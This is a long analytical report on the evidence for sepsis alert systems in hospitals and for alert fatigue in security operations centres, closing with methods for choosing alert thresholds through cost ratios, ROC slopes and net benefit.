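A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to a summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026).

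Neither result shows that the alert caused the benefit. Every patient in these comparisons had an alert, so the studies compare responses to TREWS and can't show what would have happened without it. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm, and the patients whose alerts they confirmed differed from the others.

The problem is clearest with antibiotics. A doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis will usually confirm the alert and order antibiotics, while a doctor who doesn't think so will do neither. Patients with confirmed alerts would therefore get antibiotics sooner even if the alerts had no influence on any doctor's diagnosis. Comparing patients by whether a clinician evaluated the alert in time, regardless of whether they confirmed it, partly avoids this problem. In that comparison, the difference in time to antibiotics was smaller, at 1.12 hours.

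But prompt evaluation may be a sign of better conditions. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could deliver worse care with or without an alert.

The comparison of deaths has the same weakness, called confounding. Suppose an alert has no effect on anyone, and a hospital flags 10,000 patients with sepsis. Of these, 6,000 have clear symptoms and a 12% risk of death, and 4,000 have unclear symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 80% of the alerts in the first group and 40% in the second.

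| | Alert confirmed | Alert not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms | 4,800 patients, 576 deaths | 1,200 patients, 144 deaths |
| Unclear symptoms | 1,600 patients, 320 deaths | 2,400 patients, 480 deaths |
| All patients | 6,400 patients, 896 deaths (14.0%) | 3,600 patients, 624 deaths (17.3%) |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower among the confirmed patients, as in the TREWS study, even though this alert has prevented no deaths. An analyst could remove the difference here by comparing patients with similar symptoms. Adams and colleagues adjusted in this way for as many factors as they could, so confounding could explain their result only through differences they did not measure or measured poorly. These might include a doctor's impression of the patient at the bedside and the pressure on staff.

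Confounding could also make the alert seem less useful than it is. If doctors confirm alerts fastest for the patients who look closest to death, the confirmed group will have more deaths than it would otherwise. It isn't possible to tell from the study which bias is larger. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the result, because they are entitled to revenue from a licence to Bayesian Health, which one of the researchers helped found.

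Comparing patients by how the nurse responded to the alert can be misleading, as data from San Diego show. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify a physician than when the nurse gave no answer. Boussina and colleagues consider this a plausible way for COMPOSER to save lives. But patients also received antibiotics about 13 hours sooner when the nurse answered that no infection was suspected than when the nurse gave no answer, a difference just short of statistical significance. Answering that no infection is suspected gives nobody a reason to order antibiotics, so some of the 20-hour difference is probably due to differences between the patients or the staff.

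### Before-and-after studies

Comparing all patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert avoids sorting them by how clinicians responded. Boussina and colleagues did this with 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the COMPOSER alert was introduced and 1,152 from the 145 days after. In the later period, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier data predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), so the researchers estimate that mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 fewer deaths over five months.

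Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before COMPOSER to 9.5% afterwards. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a rise in deaths that the statistical model predicted but that did not happen. The prediction may be right, since the model accounted for seasons and changes in the patients, but the estimated benefit depends heavily on it. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

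Treatment improved modestly. Clinicians gave the full set of recommended sepsis care to 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%. The share who received antibiotics on time rose by less than two percentage points, which seems a small change to account for a 17% relative fall in deaths.

An alert can also change which patients count as having sepsis. Doctors who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases, and these lower the death rate even if nobody's chance of survival improves. San Diego had about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 after. If the additional patients were all mild cases who would have survived anyway, they alone would have lowered mortality from 10.3% to about 9.3%. The median severity of illness did not change, which counts against this explanation, but a modest number of milder cases might not shift the median.

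This kind of shift occurred at a 900-bed teaching hospital after it introduced an electronic alert and then a sepsis response team. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* reports that patients identified afterwards had less severe clinical and laboratory abnormalities. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of death were 29% lower once the response team was in place. Even with perfect adjustment, the study couldn't separate the alert's effect from the team's.

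Reviews that combine such studies with trials report substantial benefits. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (2022) found a 29% lower risk, but only six of its 36 studies were randomised. It also used the pooled result of the other 30 as the starting point for analysing the trials, so any bias in those 30 carried over into the final estimate.

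### Randomised trials

SCREEN is by far the largest randomised trial, with 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of wards switch to the intervention in random order. The qSOFA alert ran on all wards from the start, but staff could see it only after their ward had switched.

Before adjustment, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on the other wards. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). This is equivalent to one death avoided for about every 206 patients screened.

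The raw and adjusted results differ because of the trial's design and the pandemic. More wards had visible alerts as the trial went on, so patients in the visible-alert group tended to arrive later. Of these patients, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. The results clearly needed some adjustment, and the researchers had planned their analysis in advance. But the raw figures were almost the same in both groups, so the estimated benefit depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of the alert from the effect of time.

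The other outcomes are mixed. Patients with visible alerts were less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure, but they had more emergency "code blue" calls, new dialysis and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. Extra treatment prompted by the alerts could have caused some of these problems. Or the later patients may have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed, in which case the trial may have underestimated the benefit.

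A smaller trial at a US academic hospital found no benefit from a rule-based alert, even though the alert's PPV was about 61%. When a ward patient met the criteria, the software randomly either paged a specialist nurse, and often the patient's doctor, or paged no one. Among the 1,123 patients, 35.0% of those whose alerts were sent had a new antibiotic order within three hours, compared with 36.7% of those whose alerts were withheld. Deaths did not differ significantly either.

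Two-thirds of the patients in both groups were already receiving antibiotics when the alert fired. In a survey about some of the true alerts, 58% of doctors said the alert had not identified a real change in the patient's condition. The alerts were correct but late, so raising the PPV would not have solved this problem. The hospital also ended the trial early to give everyone the alert, which left too few patients to rule out a modest benefit.

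*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes two emergency department trials that did find faster treatment. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, an early warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks (a median of 24.1, compared with 22.5). The flag came from Epic's sepsis score, so even a model that did poorly in outside tests may help when an alert goes to someone who can speed up treatment. But the trial tested the flag and the message together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

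The other trial tested a machine-learning model at a Thai hospital. The alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Staff were already treating most patients quickly, so the alert could do little to speed up treatment.

Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients received them an average of only five minutes sooner with alerts. The researchers concluded that they had too little evidence to recommend sepsis screening, whereas the 2026 SCCM guidelines recommend it for high-risk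 patients. The review does not include SCREEN, which was published after the review's search ended in June 2024. SCREEN's adjusted estimate is close to the pooled one and much more precise, but it comes from a single health setting during a pandemic.

Another trial may help hospitals decide who should receive alerts. It began in November 2023, aimed to enrol 12,284 patients, and randomly assigned them to rule-based alerts for nurses, prescribing clinicians, both or neither. The trial listing site Syfrah records it as completed. The main outcome is time to sepsis treatment, so the trial could show whether alerting a second person speeds up care enough to justify the extra alerts.

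## What happens to alerts in security operations centres?

Security operations centres (SOCs) can seldom compare an analyst's response to an alert with what later happened, as hospitals can when a clinician responds to a sepsis alert. SOC analysts may receive thousands of alerts a day about intrusions that succeed only a few times a year, and if an analyst closes a true alert by mistake, nobody may ever notice. Researchers have worked out what caused most of the alerts at one centre, but they know about analysts' responses mostly from interviews and surveys.

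### From detection to a closed alert

Several tools monitor an organisation's computers at once. Some inspect network traffic, and others run on individual machines. Many use written rules, often called signatures, that describe something suspicious, such as a known piece of malicious software (malware), and raise an alert when they find a match. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the alerts from all the tools, along with ordinary activity logs, and can combine several weak signals into one alert.

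Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, give an example of such a combination. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be innocent, but if all three occur on one computer within a day, malware may be stealing data. They also report that a single tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week on one company's network, all from six rules.

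Analysts then triage the alerts, which means deciding which to investigate further. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 passes up, a step called escalation. Tier 3 analysts reconstruct past attacks and look for intruders that the tools have missed.

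Triage depends on knowing the organisation as well as the technology. One team interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) had spent time investigating a large flow of data from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company.

An analyst's options for responding to a true alert depend on who employs them. In-house analysts can agree on a response with a colleague. An outsourced centre watches the networks of several customers and often has no authority to shut anything down, so its analysts follow a written procedure (a playbook) and notify the customer. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts at such centres are afraid not to report alerts, so they report many to be safe. False alarms usually make people respond less, but here analysts report more, which passes the burden of handling alerts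 on to the customer, who may then start ignoring the reports.

When an analyst closes an alert, the label can mean that the alert was false, that the activity was real but harmless, or that the attack was real but failed. The security company Rapid7 (2021) explains how imprecise labels can mislead models later trained on them. Suppose a malicious script tries to contact an attacker's server, but defenders have already redirected that connection somewhere safe. Analysts might close the alert as "benign" to avoid bothering the customer. If the company then trains a model on a year of such labels, the model will learn to treat these scripts as harmless and miss them in real attacks.

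A count of closed alerts is therefore as ambiguous as a count of nurses who answered "no infection suspected". According to earlier research cited by Alahmadi and colleagues, some centres also judge analysts by how many cases they close. This gives analysts a reason to close alerts quickly even if they are not tired of them.

### Axelsson's argument about rare intrusions

The classic explanation for the number of false alerts comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small office with a few dozen computers that logs 1,000,000 records of activity a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about 10 records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

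If the detection tool catches both intrusions and raises a false alert for one in 100,000 harmless events, the office gets two true alerts and one false alert a day. The tool's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are true, is then about two-thirds. If the tool catches only 70% of intrusions with the same false alert rate, the PPV falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but raises a false alert for one in 1,000 harmless events, the office gets about 100 false alerts a day and the PPV is 2%.

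One false alert per 1,000 harmless events is a specificity of 99.9%. The second Epic sepsis model had a specificity of 96% at the best of the four health systems that tested it, where one in five alerts was true. Intrusion detection needs far higher specificity because intrusions are much rarer than sepsis. Axelsson (1999), an earlier version of the paper, puts the necessary false alarm rate at about one in 100,000 and says this rate may be unattainable.

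Axelsson's evidence is weaker for the part of his argument about people. He thought operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alerts were false, even if there were few enough alerts to investigate them all. He based this on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, and acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

Later results suggest he was too pessimistic. In the chemical plant experiments, when checking was quick, most people kept checking alarms even though half were false. Air traffic controllers showed no clear cry-wolf effect when a similar share of their alerts were false. An analyst with three alerts a day would probably check all of them. The bigger problem is that a larger organisation, or a tool with slightly lower specificity, produces too many alerts for anyone to check.

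Axelsson's assumption of two attempted intrusions a day is also out of date. Automated attacks now probe large networks all day, but successful intrusions are much rarer than two a day. Intrusions are therefore rare only if failed attempts are not counted.

### Correct alerts about harmless activity

An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not see false positives as a major problem, although most researchers assumed they were. To resolve this contradiction, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Five of the centres were in the UK and five were outsourced. The sample was small, and it was not random because the team recruited participants through senior managers reached through existing contacts.

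In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that the number of alerts from most intrusion detection tools is overwhelming. Estimates of how many alerts are true varied widely. One respondent estimated one in every 100 alerts investigated, and another estimated 50 in every 200.

The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives at his or her centre, though the analyst added that "we still have to look at them". Other interviewees divided what are usually called false positives into false alarms and benign triggers. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. In a benign trigger, the rule has correctly detected the activity it describes, but that activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may look for outdated versions of Java, which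 attackers can exploit. The alerts are correct, but many companies keep old versions for business reasons and don't want an alert for each one.

Benign triggers resemble the drug interaction alerts that correctly match two drugs a patient has taken together for years. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that most alerts are benign triggers, and the researchers concluded that these made up most of the 99%. The interviews can't establish this because nobody counted the alerts, but the distinction could explain why staff in the earlier study weren't worried about false positives. Some may not have considered a correct alert about harmless activity a false positive.

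False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. If a rule raises false alarms, someone should rewrite it. If it raises benign triggers, the rule already describes the suspicious activity correctly. The SOC needs to add information about the organisation, such as a list of computers that have permission to scan the network, or persuade the organisation to remove the cause, for example by updating Java.

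Sometimes the missing information is very simple. At one centre, analysts spent time investigating a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team, which sat right next to them, had installed the tool without telling them.

Switching off the rule is riskier, since the same activity might be an attack next time. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command for deleting data, which attackers sometimes try to insert into websites, so every sale set off an attack alert. The SOC could not turn off the rule without losing warnings of real attacks. These alerts could count as either benign triggers or false alarms, because the rule matched the words it was written to detect but there was no database command.

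Many products try to solve the problem by using machine learning to sort alerts that already exist. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research suggesting that overly broad rules create a lot of unnecessary work for analysts, and repeats a criticism of such products as "end of pipe" solutions. That criticism seems fair when rules are loosely written, but some later filtering may be unavoidable for benign triggers, because someone writing a rule for thousands of organisations can't know which activity is normal at each of them.

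### Why one centre's alerts appeared

Yang, Chen and colleagues give the most detailed count in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). They analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. For the 578 days from December 2020 to July 2022, they worked with two of the centre's analysts to sort the alerts by cause.

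| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The PPV depends heavily on what counts as a true alert. If only successful attacks count, it is 0.01%, or about 13,000 alerts for each true one. If failed attacks also count, it is 27%. If every correct match counts, it is at least 76%. Someone choosing a detection tool might care most about the 76% figure, since it reflects how well the tool does what its rules describe, while the 0.01% figure is closer to what matters to an analyst looking for an intruder.

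False alarms in the strict sense don't have their own row, because the researchers could not identify them reliably. They must be among the unknown alerts, so if the other labels are right, they make up at most 24% of the total. This supports what the interviewees told Alahmadi and colleagues, at least for this centre.

The 0.01% figure depends heavily on one attack. Only three successful attacks occurred in this period, and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without it, the share would have been about 0.0001%. The figure for benign triggers also depends on particular events. About 2.7 million came from security companies that the centre had hired to test its defences, and 92% of those concerned one software flaw, Log4j, in early 2022. Another 2.6 million were about logging failures, which are unrelated to attacks.

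The three successful attacks suggest how analysts can find a true alert among many others. In November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password, which set off no alert. The first alert came at 3:44 am, when the attacker began using the server to scan other computers, and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11 am. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, whereas the average computer set off 0.14 in four hours. In another case, someone used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, and the centre discovered it through a single relevant alert on a day with almost 25,000 others. The centre had written a rule for that activity after missing an earlier case.

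Analysts can learn that some rules nearly always flag harmless activity and that others deserve attention, so an overall PPV of 0.01% does not mean that they give every alert a 0.01% chance of being true. Yang and colleagues found that the computers in these three attacks had unusually rare combinations of alerts. But the evidence covers only attacks that the centre eventually discovered. If analysts dismissed a true alert and nobody found the intruder, the alert is among the 3.4 million unknown ones.

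The centre's analysts must have handled many alerts in bulk or left them alone, because there were too many to check individually. Software handled 45% of the alerts, often by blocking the sender, which left about 13,800 a day. Even if all nine members of the team had worked every day, each would have had more than 1,500 alerts a day, which would take more than 25 hours at one minute per alert. The study sorts alerts by cause, not by response, so it gives no override rate to compare with those from hospitals.

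It also covers only network alerts at one research centre, where outside researchers can connect to parts of the network from anywhere in the world. A bank with a closed network would probably see a different mix of alerts.

### Industry figures

Few centres publish data like this, so papers and product brochures often rely on industry surveys. In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) cite other publications as reporting that a typical company's SOC may get more than 17,000 alerts a week and that more than 51% are false, or 60% to 80% in some studies. They add from their own experience that a team of ten can process only about 300 alerts a day.

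In slides about their study, Yang and colleagues quote a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt that their team was overwhelmed. Uetz and colleagues collected reports from security operations centres describing their own success with risk-based alerting, which combines related alerts before a person sees them. Before adopting it, one centre had 7% true alerts and another had 78% false alerts.

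| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% false | One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues | A personal estimate |
| 51% false, or 60% to 80% | Other publications, repeated by Wu and colleagues | Alerts that someone considered false |
| 78% false | One SOC, quoted by Uetz and colleagues | Alerts before a change of method |
| 51% overwhelmed | Survey quoted by Yang and colleagues | How staff felt |
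| 0.01% from successful attacks | Alert logs and incident reports at one centre | Alerts later matched to an attack |

The estimates differ partly because respondents count different things. One may count raw alerts from every tool, and another only the few that remain after the SIEM has combined them. Some will count benign triggers and failed attacks as false alerts, and others won't. At the Illinois centre, that choice alone moves the share of false alerts from at most 24% to 99.99%, a wider gap than the range of the industry estimates. Centres also use different tools and face different numbers of attacks.

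Some of the companies that publish these figures also sell products to reduce alert fatigue. Vectra AI's *What We Learned from Analyzing Millions of Alerts* states that every false positive increases analyst fatigue, and recommends AI that picks out the activity that matters, the kind of product Vectra sells. A count of false positives can't establish the claim about fatigue without some measure of how analysts responded, though the claim may well be true.

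A survey can show that staff feel overloaded, which matters for their wellbeing and may lead some to quit. But staff usually don't know how many true alerts they dismissed, so a survey can't measure that. A single survey also can't show a lasting fall in appropriate responses, which is what alert fatigue means here.

### How analysts cope

According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts coping with a long stream of mostly useless alerts skim the queue by severity, rely too much on the tool's severity scores, and write blanket rules that suppress whole groups of alerts. Intruders can then go unnoticed if their activity sets off only low-severity alerts or falls under a suppression rule.

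The survey cites Alahmadi and colleagues for this, but their evidence is more limited. In their questionnaire, 47% of respondents said they process alerts by severity, and 58% said they use their knowledge of normal network activity. Neither answer shows that respondents ignore other alerts. Interviewees also described reviewing and adjusting rules to remove useless alerts, which is a normal part of the job. Nobody can tell whether an analyst did this carefully or just to clear the queue unless they know which alerts the rules suppressed.

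The interviews do give some support to learned distrust. One incident responder had little respect for alerts from commercial tools that don't explain what triggered them. A lead analyst said that without the underlying data it was impossible to confirm whether anything bad had happened, and the researchers report that such uncertainty can lead analysts not to act. By contrast, analysts respected alerts from rules they had written themselves for the network they were watching. Doctors and nurses at Johns Hopkins similarly preferred sepsis alerts that they could check at the bedside.

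Ndichu and colleagues use a broad definition of alert fatigue, which emerges when at least one of three measures exceeds the level a centre will tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false positive rate, or the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. A centre with too few staff or a poor tool could therefore have alert fatigue even if its analysts responded as well as ever to the alerts they opened. The third measure is closest to this report's working definition, but accuracy might also fall during a shift because people get tired, whatever the alerts are like.

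The survey cites analysts' own impressions and practitioner reports as evidence that accuracy falls. Only a few of its 87 core studies of AI methods tested a method in a working centre or on data from one. Most used public test data or simulations, which can show whether software ranks alerts well but not whether analysts make better decisions over months of use.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Researchers and journalists often use the case to illustrate alert fatigue. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses.

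The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November with login details they had apparently stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of the month, they had put malware on most of Target's tills. On 30 November, and again around midnight on 2 December, they installed more malware to move the stolen data out. A FireEye detection tool reportedly raised urgent alerts each time, and antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November.

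Target's security team did not act on the alerts, and it had not allowed the FireEye tool to delete malware automatically. The data began to leave the network on 2 December. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department ten days later.

Alahmadi and colleagues report that a security team in Bangalore noticed an alert and escalated it to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. In *Written Testimony* (2014), John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, said that staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and that the company was asking "hard questions" about the judgments they had made.

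Mulligan also testified that Target's systems logged more than a billion activities a day, which software narrowed down to a few hundred events for the SOC. Staff opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. This is far fewer than the 13,800 alerts a day left for analysts in Illinois, though each may have needed more work.

The Senate staff noted that the FireEye alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", and that Target's staff might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alerts often. They did not find that Target's analysts had alert fatigue. Their report does not establish how often the system raised alerts or how many of the earlier ones were false, and it does not compare the analysts' responses in November with those a few months earlier.

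*Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, relays comments from outside experts who found it understandable that Target ignored the alerts. Two of them said that most FireEye customers turn off automatic deletion because the tool sometimes flags harmless data and can hold up email and web traffic. The post also mentions a breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where intruders set off almost 60,000 alerts that staff took for false positives. These comments make alert fatigue at Target more plausible, but they are not evidence about its analysts.

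Alert fatigue at Target is therefore an inference. The analysts in Minneapolis may have stopped taking such alerts seriously, but they may also have misread this one, been unsure who was responsible for it, or lacked information that would have made the danger clear. Target's investigation might have settled the matter, but it was unfinished at the time. *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), the record of the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing, includes written answers in which Target said it expected to complete its forensic analysis later in 2014.

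### How security differs from medicine

Researchers disagree about the definition of sepsis, but they can apply any one definition to every patient, including those without an alert. Security staff have no equivalent way to find the attacks that their tools missed. The Illinois centre knew about 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Its network alerts revealed seven, and account owners or other outside parties and tools revealed the other four. The alerts' sensitivity for known attacks was thus about 64%, but the true figure is probably lower because the count excludes any attack that nobody discovered.

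Even the labels on known activity can be wrong. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data was active on 573 of the 578 days. The researchers found that it was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

Analysts also get less feedback than clinicians. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert will often see within a day or two whether the patient gets worse. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear nothing for months, and can't tell from that silence whether the decision was right or the intruder is still there. Outsourced analysts may depend on the customer even to learn whether an alert they reported was useful. The Illinois centre took an average of 53 days to investigate the attacks it discovered. By contrast, the students in the plant experiments heard a buzzer after each mistake during practice, which made it much easier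 to learn how far to trust the alarms.

Attackers can also adapt to a SOC's defences, whereas sepsis doesn't respond to a hospital's alert threshold. A rule's past sensitivity may therefore be a poor guide to its future sensitivity, and an exception that was safe when analysts wrote it may become unsafe. Outsiders also greatly affect the alert burden. In early 2018, outside machines infected with a new version of the Mirai malware scanned the Illinois centre's network and set off an unusually large number of alerts.

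## Where should the alert threshold be set?

A hospital or security operations centre that installs a flagging system usually has to choose an alert threshold, trading missed events against false alerts. The standard rule from decision theory doesn't account for how people respond to the alerts. If people respond less when there are more alerts or when fewer of them are true, the best threshold can be much higher than the one the rule gives.

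### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a patient has a probability p of sepsis. If the patient does have sepsis, an alert brings a benefit B, such as earlier antibiotics. If not, it has a cost C, such as a nurse's time or an unnecessary blood test. The expected benefit of an alert is p × B, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when:

p ÷ (1 − p) > C ÷ B

The system should raise an alert when the odds that the patient has sepsis exceed the harm of a false alert divided by the benefit of a true one. If a true alert does nine times as much good as a false alert does harm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%.

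This resembles the earlier rule for a person who can't check whether an alert is true, but that rule used the PPV, an average over all alerts. The alert threshold concerns the patient who only just qualifies for an alert. Most flagged patients have a higher risk than this patient, so the PPV is higher than the risk at the threshold. If a hospital lowers the threshold until the PPV falls to 10%, the last patients it adds have a risk below 10%, and alerts about them do more harm than good by the hospital's own standard.

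*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to security alerts, replacing the common default threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if missing an attack is no worse than investigating a false alert. It also adds a safety margin, so analysts still receive an alert that scores slightly below the threshold if the software is very uncertain about it.

The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 10% of the patients given a risk of 10% go on to have the event. The Epic sepsis score isn't a probability, so a hospital that wants alerts at a 10% risk can't simply set the threshold to a score of 10. Even with a calibrated score, an arbitrary threshold can be badly wrong. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours, with a threshold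 fixed at 72%. Because the event rate was only 4.4%, just 621 of 160,748 scores reached the threshold, and the system caught 4.3% of the periods that came before a deterioration.

The developers now derive the threshold from the fitted model. At a threshold of 15.3%, the system caught 35.2% of those periods with a PPV of 27.9%. That threshold maximises F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV, so it still ignores the consequences of each kind of mistake.

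### Finding the threshold on a ROC curve

A hospital whose score isn't calibrated can instead apply the rule to past results, using the number of true and false alerts each threshold would have produced. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. Each threshold is a point on the curve, and lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right.

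In the example of 10,000 admissions, 400 of them with sepsis, the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Suppose a higher threshold on the same model gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 94%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 320 | 240 |
| False alerts | 1,920 | 576 |
| PPV | 14.3% | 29.4% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 7.0 | 3.4 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 80 true alerts and 1,344 false ones, or 16.8 false alerts for each true one. The lower threshold is therefore better only if a true alert is worth more than 16.8 false ones. On the ROC curve, sensitivity rises by 20 percentage points while the false positive rate rises by 14, so the line between the two points has a slope of about 1.43. In general, lowering the threshold pays as long as:

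slope of the ROC curve > (C ÷ B) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

At a base rate of 4%, the ratio of non-events to events is 24. If a true alert is worth nine false ones, the slope has to be at least 24 ÷ 9, or 2.67, and the hospital should keep the higher threshold. If a true alert is worth 19 false ones, a slope of 1.26 is enough and the lower threshold is better. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025) draw this in *Partial VOROS* as parallel lines with the required slope. All points on a line have the same weighted total of missed events and false alerts, and the best threshold is where the curve touches the line with the lowest total. A rarer event makes the lines steeper, which moves the best point towards fewer alerts.

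Lowering the threshold can add alerts that are less productive than the average number needed to evaluate suggests. At the lower threshold, staff check 7 patients for each one with sepsis, but among the 1,424 patients flagged only at that threshold, they check about 18 for each case. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* reports a similar figure for a 24-bed ward. Adding alerts for any single very abnormal vital sign there would detect about one more event every ten days but produce 14 more alerts in that time, 13 of them false.

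*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* measured this trade-off at a UK hospital for NEWS2, a bedside score that nurses calculate from vital signs. Around the usual thresholds, each gain of 10 percentage points in sensitivity multiplied the number of alerts by 1.8, so a gain of 20 points would multiply it by about 3.2, compared with 2.7 in the worked example. Because of this trade-off, Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend reporting a warning score's sensitivity alongside a measure of workload, such as the number needed to evaluate or the rate of alerts.

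### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the true and false alerts at a given threshold into one number. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare it to a wine importer's profit, which has to convert euros and dollars into one currency. The exchange rate here is the number of true alerts that one false alert cancels out:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ N) − (false alerts ÷ N) × pt ÷ (1 − pt)

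N is the number of cases, and pt is the lowest probability at which someone would act. The last term is the odds at that probability, which by the cost-ratio rule equals C ÷ B. For example, *Extensions to decision curve analysis* considers a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Vickers and colleagues give an example of 100 men, 25 of whom have an aggressive prostate cancer. Biopsying all of them finds all 25 cancers, with 75 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying only those who test positive on a new blood test finds 22 cancers, with 50 unnecessary biopsies. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary ones per cancer found. The net benefit per 100 men is then 25 − 75 ÷ 9, or 16.7, for biopsying everyone and 22 − 50 ÷ 9, or 16.4,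 for using the test, so using the test is slightly worse. For a urologist who would do at most 5 biopsies per cancer, a threshold probability of 20%, using the test is better, by 9.5 to 6.3.

Doctors will disagree about the exchange rate, so analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. This plot, called a decision curve, also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. Analysts can set the range by asking, for example, how many patients a nurse would be willing to check to find one with sepsis. The next table gives the net benefit of the two sepsis thresholds for four possible answers, in true alerts per 10,000 admissions.

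| Patients a nurse would check to find one case | False alerts worth one true alert | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 281 | 228 |
| 20 | 19 | 219 | 210 |
| 10 | 9 | 107 | 176 |
| 5 | 4 | −160 | 96 |

Having no alerts gives a net benefit of zero. If nurses are willing to check at most five patients to find one case, the hospital would do better switching the system off than running it at the lower threshold.

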